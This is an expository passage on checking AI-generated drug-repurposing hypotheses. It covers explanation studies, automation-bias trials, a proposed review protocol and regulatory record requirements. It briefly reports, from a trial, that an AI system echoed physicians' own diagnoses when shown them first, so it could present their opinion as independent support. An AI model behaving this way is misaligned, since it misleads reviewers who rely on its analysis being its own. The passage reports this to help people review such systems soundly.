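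Hypotheses also change in response to results, and the record of a failure can be lost when they do. When Co-Scientist moved binimetinib from relapsed patients to first treatment, it created a new hypothesis with its own untested assumptions. The record should give this new hypothesis its own version number and keep the earlier trial attached. A reviewer can then see that version 1 failed and ask whether the reason also applies to version 2.

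The record should list the candidates nobody tested and identify who chose which ones to test. Otherwise readers could credit the system with its experts' choices, and nobody could later calculate a fair hit rate. The record should cover failed candidates in as much detail as successful ones, because sharing those failures would begin to fill the gap in negative results that Co-Scientist's developers describe.

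## How clinicians respond to explanations and how to organise the review

Every check so far relies on a person who can tell a sound rationale from a weak one. The study that comes closest to testing this for drug hypotheses predates the current AI agents. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a neural network that learned from a knowledge graph and ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases. Twelve medical experts judged some of its predictions with and without an explanation.

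### What a path through the graph shows

TxGNN explains a prediction with paths that lead from the drug to the disease through the knowledge graph. *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI* (2023), an earlier design study by Wang, Huang and colleagues from the same group, gives ibuprofen as an example. Much as a pharmacologist would explain the drug, the path runs from ibuprofen to COX, the protein the drug inhibits, then to the arachidonic acid pathway, where COX helps to make substances that cause pain, and finally to pain.

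The software scores each relation in the graph from 0 to 1 according to how much the predictions depend on it. To test these scores, Huang and colleagues kept only the relations above 0.5, about 15% of the graph. On a measure where 1 is perfect, TxGNN's performance barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the other 85%, it fell to 0.628. This is stronger evidence that the explanations reflect how the model reached its predictions than exists for most written explanations from language models. However, the test covered a large part of the graph at once rather than the few paths a user sees.

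A path can reflect the model's reasoning and still be weak evidence. TxGNN's top candidate for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development, was the sleeping pill zolpidem. One path connects them because the gene behind the syndrome and the gene for one of zolpidem's targets are both active in the prefrontal cortex, as are many other genes. A participant in the design study said that a path through a shared body part was "more like a correlation rather than a causation".

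Paths can also mislead reviewers about whether a drug would help or harm patients. The design study's tool connected orphenadrine, a drug used in Parkinson's disease, to Alzheimer's disease through several proteins, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge advice in some studies against using such drugs in Alzheimer's patients. For drug D, a path from D to protein P to the disease would cover the binding link and the disease link, but not the dose or the animal studies.

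### Twelve experts and 16 predictions

The participants were five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. They saw 16 of the model's predictions, 12 of them correct. For each one, they decided whether the drug could treat the disease and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Huang and colleagues compare paths with the model's confidence score alone. The design study reports two more formats: a list of important neighbours of the drug and the disease in the graph, and a web of connected entities. The participants and the shared figures match exactly, so the two papers appear to report one experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Each participant judged four predictions in each format, for a total of 48 judgements per format.

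| What participants saw | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 54% | 2.4 | 18 seconds |
| Score and neighbours | 54% | 2.7 | 93 seconds |
| Score and web | 67% | 3.2 | 92 seconds |
| Score and paths | 79% | 3.5 | 58 seconds |

Only the paths made participants significantly more accurate than the score alone. With the list of neighbours, participants spent five times as long and were no more accurate. Most used the list as background and supplied the connection between drug and disease from their own knowledge. Wang and colleagues conclude that an explanation should resemble the way experts already reason. One participant called the web "so much better than others" during the tutorial, but preferred the paths after making real judgements. A developer who only asks clinicians which display they like may therefore choose the wrong one.

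The displays also caused some confusion. A thicker line meant that a relation had more influence on the model's output, but users could easily mistake it for a stronger biological effect. Five participants wanted more detail about the entities and relations, such as how a protein takes part in a pathway.

Accuracy rose from 54% to 79%, which is only four percentage points above the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting all 16 predictions. The experiment attached paths to both correct and wrong predictions, but the reported accuracy combines the two. If the study spread the predictions evenly, 36 of the 48 judgements with paths concerned correct predictions and 12 concerned wrong ones. Participants got 38 right, which they could have done with very different patterns of accepting and rejecting predictions. The table applies two possibilities to the earlier example of 200 candidate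 drugs, eight of which work.

| | Lenient reviewers | Strict reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 36 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 2 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 79% | 79% |
| Drugs they would accept from the list of 200 | 168 | about 38 |
| Working drugs among those accepted | 8 | about 6 |

Review would save a laboratory anywhere from almost none of its work, with the lenient reviewers, to most of it, with the strict ones. Huang and colleagues report that the paths made participants more confident in correct predictions. To judge whether that confidence was useful, a reader would also need to know how the paths changed participants' confidence in wrong predictions.

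Wang and colleagues did not see participants blindly trust the explanations. All 12 said they had consulted their own knowledge first, and nine said they still examined the explanation when that knowledge was enough to decide. When participants didn't know the drug or the disease, they judged whether the path looked relevant. Reviewers of new hypotheses will often lack that knowledge too.

In one interview, a pain specialist said he planned to pick candidates with sensible explanations, confirm the mechanism and check for adverse effects. He would then prescribe the drug to some patients whom standard treatment had not helped, and run a clinical trial if it seemed to work. He would therefore first test the hypothesis on patients outside a trial.

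### Flawed advice in diagnosis

The experiments on over-reliance described here all involve diagnosis, so their results may not carry over to drug hypotheses. Unlike the TxGNN accuracy figures, they separate right advice from wrong advice.

In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with an AI model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them also received explanations in the form of heat maps, which highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced the model. Some of the models were deliberately biased. The table gives the change in accuracy from a baseline of about 73%, as reported in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* and in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

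| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. Clinicians could see this fault, but the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points they had lost. Explanations may add little even when the advice is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase was not significant.

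Written explanations have had more success. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, and by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where its advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage.

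Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was wrong.

| Format of the wrong advice | Explanation correct | Explanation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 63% | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30% |

A faulty explanation did not make radiologists less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. This fits the study by Afolabi and colleagues, where physicians scored three models almost equally for logical consistency but not for accuracy. The result for the list of five is surprising, because doctors consider alternatives partly to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. A ranked list of drugs has a similar form, so reviewers should be careful with the drug ranked first. The comparison between formats is rough, however, because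 GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, the failed cases differed between formats, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without help.

Training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect physicians from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

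Half of the physicians received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

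Correct early suggestions from an AI tool can make its later errors harder to catch. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. This is another reason to keep checking citations after the first few prove correct.

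Clinicians could over-rely on AI more when reviewing drug hypotheses than when making diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. An experienced radiologist can often recognise pneumonia, but nobody yet knows whether a proposed drug works. However, a reviewer of drug hypotheses has hours rather than minutes to decide, can open the sources and has no patient waiting.

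The format of the experiments is another reason for caution. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised evidence on language-model support comes from fixed written cases. The models in these trials are also well behind current ones. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but reviewers who rarely see an error may stop looking for one.

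### Citations as a reason for trust

Citations may lead reviewers to trust a prediction before they have read the sources. In *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex*, Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2026) asked seven bioinformaticians and one clinician to assess examples from ChatDRex, a multi-agent system for drug repurposing. The participants were confident that the system's predictions were accurate because it included sources and the links between entities in its knowledge graph.

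That response is reasonable if they read the sources but risky if they only saw that sources were cited. The questionnaire covered only trust and ease of use, so its results can't show whether they read them. A developer could find out by logging which sources reviewers open. A stronger test would give some reviewers a report with its real citations and others the same report with irrelevant papers cited instead. If both groups trusted the report equally, the content of the cited papers would not be affecting their trust.

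### From millions of pairs to a shortlist

Every Cure, a nonprofit that looks for new uses for existing drugs, has to narrow its candidates before people can review them. Its MATRIX platform scores every drug against every disease. According to *MATRIX*, a description by ARPA-H, the US government agency that funds the work, there are about 3,000 approved drugs, a similar number of treatable diseases and 9,000 more diseases without an approved therapy. That makes about 36 million pairs, and reviewing each for one minute would take 600,000 hours. The project's second phase will take at least 30 candidates to laboratory or clinical validation, or about one pair in a million.

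Every Cure warns that the scores "indicate biological plausibility, not repurposing potential". It estimates medical need separately, with an index that uses a language model to quantify how much each disease lacks good treatment. Human experts also take part, and the organisation lists a 2025 preprint on integrating their expertise into the platform. Its dataset page and ARPA-H's description do not give the criteria medical reviewers use to accept or reject a high-scoring pair, so another organisation couldn't copy the process from these sources.

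Reviewers can easily rate plausibility and potential separately. D might rate highly for plausibility because it blocks a protein that is overactive in the disease, but its potential would be low because of the problem with its dose. A single overall score might put D in the middle of the list without showing the reason for doubt.

### A review protocol

The protocol below is a proposal based on these studies, none of which tested it as a whole.

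| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Record a judgement before seeing the system's rationale | Tested in diagnosis, with no significant overall benefit |
| 2. Read the evidence against the hypothesis first | Inference |
| 3. Choose which claims to check by their consequences | Inference |
| 4. Mix in hypotheses known to be false | Researchers have planted errors in experiments on diagnosis; routine use in drug review is inference |
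| 5. Use two reviewers and report their agreement | Researchers use it to grade diagnoses; its value for drug hypotheses is inference |

In the first step, the reviewer sees only the proposal, "drug D for this disease, by blocking P", and writes down how likely it is to succeed in the laboratory and what evidence would change that estimate. If the reviewer later raises the estimate from 10% to 60%, the team can ask which finding was responsible. If the reviewer was persuaded by good writing rather than a finding, the team should review the change.

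Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested with 70 physicians whether it matters if the physician or the AI gives an opinion first. Physicians who answered first and then saw the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The difference was not significant, but the trial could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which was a significant difference.

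That result favours the opposite order, but the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians usually gained by following the AI. Because most drug hypotheses fail, reviewers who follow the system will often be wrong. The trial therefore does not show whether making an early judgement protects reviewers from bad advice.

It also found that when physicians gave the system their three diagnoses first, the AI's own list contained all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. Reviewers should therefore keep their first judgement out of the system until it has finished its analysis. Otherwise, the system may repeat their opinion as if it were independent support.

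The second step applies the same concern to the reviewer. Everett and colleagues cite research on anchoring, the tendency of early information to sway later judgements. For D, the reviewer would start with the protein binding in Study L, the missing tissue measurements and the fact that Study R tested only prevention, and then read the case in D's favour. This order might make reviewers too negative, so a team could randomise the order for each hypothesis and compare the decisions.

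### Planted hypotheses and two reviewers

A team can't tell from ordinary reviews how many errors its reviewers miss, because nobody knows which hypotheses are false. It can measure this by planting hypotheses it knows are false, just as planted errors are used to test reviewer agents. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers used a similar method with clinicians, shuffling the explanations for recommended insulin doses in ten cases without telling them. ChatDRex's developers tested software in a similar way, with ten unsupported conclusions. One draft included the claim that the cancer drug imatinib acts on the protein EGFR, and the system's check corrected it.

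Drug reviewers need two kinds of planted hypothesis. One kind tests whether reviewers check sources, and someone alters its trail, for example by replacing the source for the dose link with an unrelated paper. The other kind tests their judgement of the hypothesis itself. Its trail is sound, but the drug later failed in a trial, and the coordinator removes everything published after that failure. The set should also include drugs that worked, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every false hypothesis.

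A small set of false hypotheses gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches seven of ten, the rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%. Catching 28 of 40 gives the same rate, but the interval narrows to 55% to 82%. A team could build up a set of 40 over several months. Reviewers should know that some hypotheses are false but not which ones, and the coordinator must remove the false ones before anyone acts on the results.

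Two reviewers should work separately and compare their decisions only at the end. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, two physicians graded each answer independently and reconciled scores that differed by more than two points. Their agreement was very high, but they had a scoring guide with sample answers, which reviewers of new drug hypotheses lack.

Raw agreement can look better than it is when reviewers reject most candidates. Suppose two reviewers judge 50 hypotheses. They both reject 40, both accept four, and disagree on six, with each accepting three that the other rejects. They agree on 88%. But each accepts 14% and rejects 86%, so they would agree by chance on 0.14² + 0.86², or about 76%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

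κ = (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50.

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers scored about halfway between, and their six disagreements are a good place to start discussion. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the reviewers right, since both may have believed the same misleading rationale.

### A time budget

Suppose the report on D contains 40 claims and each takes four minutes to check. Checking them all would take two hours and 40 minutes, and checking a sample of 12 would take 48 minutes. The sample consists of the four links, three claims about safety and five claims picked at random from the other 33. If all 12 were picked at random, the sample would include all four links only 0.5% of the time.

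| Task | Minutes, all 40 claims | Minutes, 12 claims |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement, before the rationale | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence against the hypothesis | 30 | 30 |
| Checking claims | 160 | 48 |
| Rationale and final judgement | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 212 | 100 |

These times are assumptions. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on a whole case, so ten minutes for a first judgement may be generous. Four minutes per claim is realistic only if the log stores the supporting passage. Kosmos's developers allow 15 minutes to read a paper, so a reviewer who had to read one for each of 12 claims would need three hours.

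Checking only five of the 33 less important claims at random gives limited protection. If four of the 33 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one of them is 50%. A second reviewer can raise this chance to 78% without either reviewer checking more claims. Both should check the seven important claims, so that the team can measure their agreement, but each should check a different random five of the other 33, so that together they cover ten.

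Even the shorter review takes much longer than generating a report. At M-Reason's three minutes per report, a system could produce 20 reports in an hour. At 100 minutes per review, one reviewer would need 33 hours to assess them, and five planted hypotheses would add about eight more. The order of the steps can save some of that time, because a reviewer who confirms a broken link in the evidence for a drug can stop there. If 12 of the 20 hypotheses were each rejected within 40 minutes, the 20 reviews would take about 21 hours instead of 33.

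## What regulators and journals require of the record

A reviewer can check a record only if someone kept it and will share it. Whether outsiders can require this depends mainly on how people use the hypothesis. While drug D is only an idea in a laboratory, hardly anyone outside can demand the log. More people can ask for records once someone publishes the idea, applies to test D in patients, or sells software that recommends D.

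| Stage | Who can demand records | What they can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory idea | Employer, funder or research partner | Whatever the contract or the institution's rules specify |
| Publication | Journal | A statement of how the authors used AI, and any data or code its policy covers |
| Trial application | Drug regulator and ethics committee | Evidence on dose and safety, support for any AI model behind it, and protected electronic records |
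| Advice about a patient | Regulators of medical devices and, in the EU, of AI | The basis of the recommendation, evidence that the software is safe, and automatic logs |

### Laboratory research

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for regulatory decisions. It explicitly excludes drug discovery. Ranking 200 drugs and putting D first is discovery, so the draft would not apply even if the system had invented the evidence for all four links.

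The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A product that hospitals also use to treat patients would not qualify, but that alone would not make it high-risk, the category with the strictest duties. According to *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026), an article by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, most uses of AI in the life cycle of a medicine fall outside the high-risk requirements.

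These exclusions are reasonable, since a bad idea at this stage wastes laboratory time but doesn't put a patient at risk. But the laboratory creates much of the evidence trail before anyone can require it. If a company applies three years later to run a trial of D, and the laboratory has deleted the agent's searches, nobody can tell the regulator whether the agent searched for failed trials.

Joint principles from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) come closest to filling the gap. Under the sixth of the ten principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), developers should document the origin of data, the processing steps and the analytical decisions "in a detailed, traceable, and verifiable manner". The EMA describes the principles as running from early research to safety monitoring, but the document lists only the nonclinical, clinical,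 post-marketing and manufacturing phases. It is therefore unclear how much of the search for a hypothesis it covers. The guidance is also broad and not legally binding.

### Publication and the decision record

Suppose the laboratory tests D and submits a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says that journals should require authors to disclose their use of AI-assisted technologies at submission, according to a guide from the University of Göttingen. Publishers also have their own rules. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge and the PLOS Medicine Staff Editors, 2026) describes recent changes to PLOS's rules.

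The human authors remain responsible for the work. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an AI agent can't be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible. Scientists who use one must oversee it, disclose its contribution and answer questions about the research. If a reader finds that the citation for D's dose link covers only blood, the authors can't refer the reader to the agent.

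In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, although AI now helps researchers decide what to study. Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work, so that others can check them.

The sentence "We used an AI agent to identify candidate drugs" could describe very different projects. The agent might have ranked 200 drugs, after which the team tested its first choice, or the team might have favoured one drug from the start and asked the agent for supporting papers. If the drug works in the laboratory, the result is some evidence that the agent can pick good drugs if the team followed its ranking, but evidence only about the team's judgement if they had already chosen the drug.

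Published papers rarely let readers tell such cases apart. UC OSPO Network's *Who did the thinking* reports a review of 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which approaches it suggested, or which of those the researchers accepted, rejected or revised. The network offers its own tool for recording these decisions, so it stands to benefit from the finding, and drug researchers may keep different records. Its list of missing items is still a practical starting point. A record for D based on that list might look like this invented example.

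| Choice | AI's suggestion | Researchers' decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug to test | D, ranked first of 200 | Accepted, because D was cheap and already in stock |
| Animal experiment | Treat mice before the disease begins, as in Study R | Rejected, because patients are already ill when treatment starts |
| Dose in mice | 50 mg per kilogram a day | Revised to 8 mg per kilogram, which corresponds to patients' 40 mg a day |

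An editor could read these three rows in a minute, whereas finding the same decisions in the system's log might take hours. The log might not even contain them, because the researchers made the final choices outside the system. It also matters that the team writes the rows as it makes the decisions, because after a successful experiment it could easily remember choosing D for its mechanism and forget that D was already in stock.

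A decision record is incomplete because people can write down only the influences they notice. If the agent showed the team ten drugs, the team can't record what it would have chosen from the other 190. The record also can't show whether the agent had good grounds for ranking D first. Adding the run number to each row would let a reader go from the decision to the full log.

A global standard may eventually require some of this. A consultation document from the International Science Council (2026) proposes that researchers disclose what they used AI for and how it may have influenced the results. It would distinguish minor assistance from contributions that replace a researcher's decisions. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research needs a shared standard for AI disclosure* (2026) describes three rounds of consultation, with support from publishers and the Committee on Publication Ethics. Authors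 could meet such a standard by answering from memory at submission, but a record kept during the work would make their answers more reliable.

### The trial application

D is already on the market, and US rules exempt some trials of marketed drugs from needing an investigational new drug application to the FDA. One condition is that the dose and the choice of patients don't significantly increase the risk. D would probably need about nine times its usual dose, so its trial would be unlikely to qualify. If it didn't, the sponsor (the company or researcher running the trial) would have to submit the application, with the animal and human evidence on safety. An ethics committee would also review the plan and could ask for whatever it needs to judge the risks to participants.

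Neither body necessarily needs to know how an AI system came to propose D. The FDA's draft on credibility, which sets out seven steps, becomes relevant if the sponsor uses AI to produce some of the evidence, such as a prediction of how much D reaches the diseased tissue.

1. Define the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role, and any other evidence the sponsor will use.
3. Assess the model risk.
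4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the role.

Model risk combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after receiving a drug that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Both factors are high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an injectable drug are, and the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A mistake would still be serious, but the model has less influence, so the risk is medium. The same reasoning would apply to D.

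| Use of the tissue prediction | Model influence | Consequence of a mistake | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole basis for the trial dose | High | High | High |
| Checked against tissue samples from patients | Low | High | Medium |

For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for full details of its design, training data and performance on independent test data. The sponsor puts the results in a credibility assessment report, which it either submits or keeps available for inspection. If the report does not show that the model is credible enough, the sponsor can use other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach or stop using the model for that purpose.

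This requires more than a complete log, because the sponsor has to compare the model's predictions with real observations. A multi-agent system would be hard to assess this way. The draft recommends that sponsors specify the data used to train any pre-trained model, and a sponsor that uses another company's commercial language model usually can't. The draft also doesn't cover AI used to write a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety or the reliability of study results. An agent could therefore write the application's summary of the evidence on D without anyone assessing that agent under the seven steps, though the sponsor would still be responsible for the summary's contents.

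The document has been a draft since January 2025, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have made it unclear how quickly the agency will carry out its AI plans. Readers looking for a newer version can also search for "super intelligence", which the FDA (2026) now uses in place of "AI" under an executive order.

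### Audit trails for electronic records

A separate, binding US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require people to keep or submit. The software must use a secure, time-stamped audit trail to record when someone creates, changes or deletes such a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the FDA can inspect and copy the trail.

In a trial of D, the rule would cover patient measurements. If someone changed a tissue concentration from 0.03 µM to 0.3 µM, an inspector could see the original value and when it changed, then ask why. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests that many agent logs may lack this protection.

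Part 11 protects a record's history, whether or not the record is correct. Suppose an agent writes "D reaches the diseased tissue" based on the blood measurements in Study K, and nobody edits the sentence. The audit trail could be perfect even though those measurements don't support the claim. The rule also doesn't require a list of the papers an agent chose not to open or the drugs it rejected.

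### Advice about a patient

The requirements change again if a company sells software that recommends D for a particular patient. US law treats such software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

1. The software does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitors.
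2. It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical studies.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is the closest US law comes to requiring an evidence trail. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the method and its supporting data in plain language, report how well it performed in clinical studies, and tell the user when patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the user is unlikely to have time to review anything, and time pressure makes automation bias worse. The guidance also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most relevant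 information first, so giving a clinician the full log of a multi-agent run would be a poor way to meet the criterion.

Two of the examples in the guidance are programs that rank approved treatments using outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies. They differ mainly in the record.

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports of the studies | Identified, with a summary of each study's strength | Not available to the user |
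| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the drug labels | Included | Not included |
| Independent review possible | Yes | No, so the software is a device |

A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, because users can't see which information it takes from the patient's record or which variables influenced its suggestions.

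The FDA might regulate software that recommends D as a device, even if its evidence trail is excellent. Under the second criterion, the FDA expects sources such as peer-reviewed clinical studies and practice guidelines, or information that someone has independently verified to a similar standard. The case for D rests on a mouse study and blood measurements, whereas the treatments in the two ranking examples already have FDA authorisation for the patient's condition. If the software also read a patient's raw genetic variants to look for changes in the gene for protein P, it would fail the first criterion. The FDA would then regulate it as a device and could require evidence that it is safe and effective.

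None of this covers a clinician who reads a research report on D and prescribes the drug off-label, because the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise. The hospital's drug committee could ask for the evidence beforehand, and a medical board or a court could ask for it if the patient came to harm.

In the EU, AI software usually counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Companies and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025, so the dates when they apply may have changed.

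Six months is short for a drug that patients may take for years. A log could also meet the duty by recording when the software ran and its inputs and outputs, yet omit the passage from Study K that a reviewer would want to read.

The American test is weak in a different way, because the guidance doesn't call for counterfactual tests of whether the studies behind a ranking determined it. The cancer program passes because a clinician can read those studies. A clinician who reads them can still make a sound decision, because they are evidence about the drugs however the software produced its ranking, but a busy clinician who trusts the order of the list has less protection.

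RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is asking for comments on a competency-based approach to devices that use generative AI, so its rules may change. In the meantime, a hospital buying such software can require in the contract that the developer keep the full logs for several years and share the results of tests in which key studies were removed or reversed.
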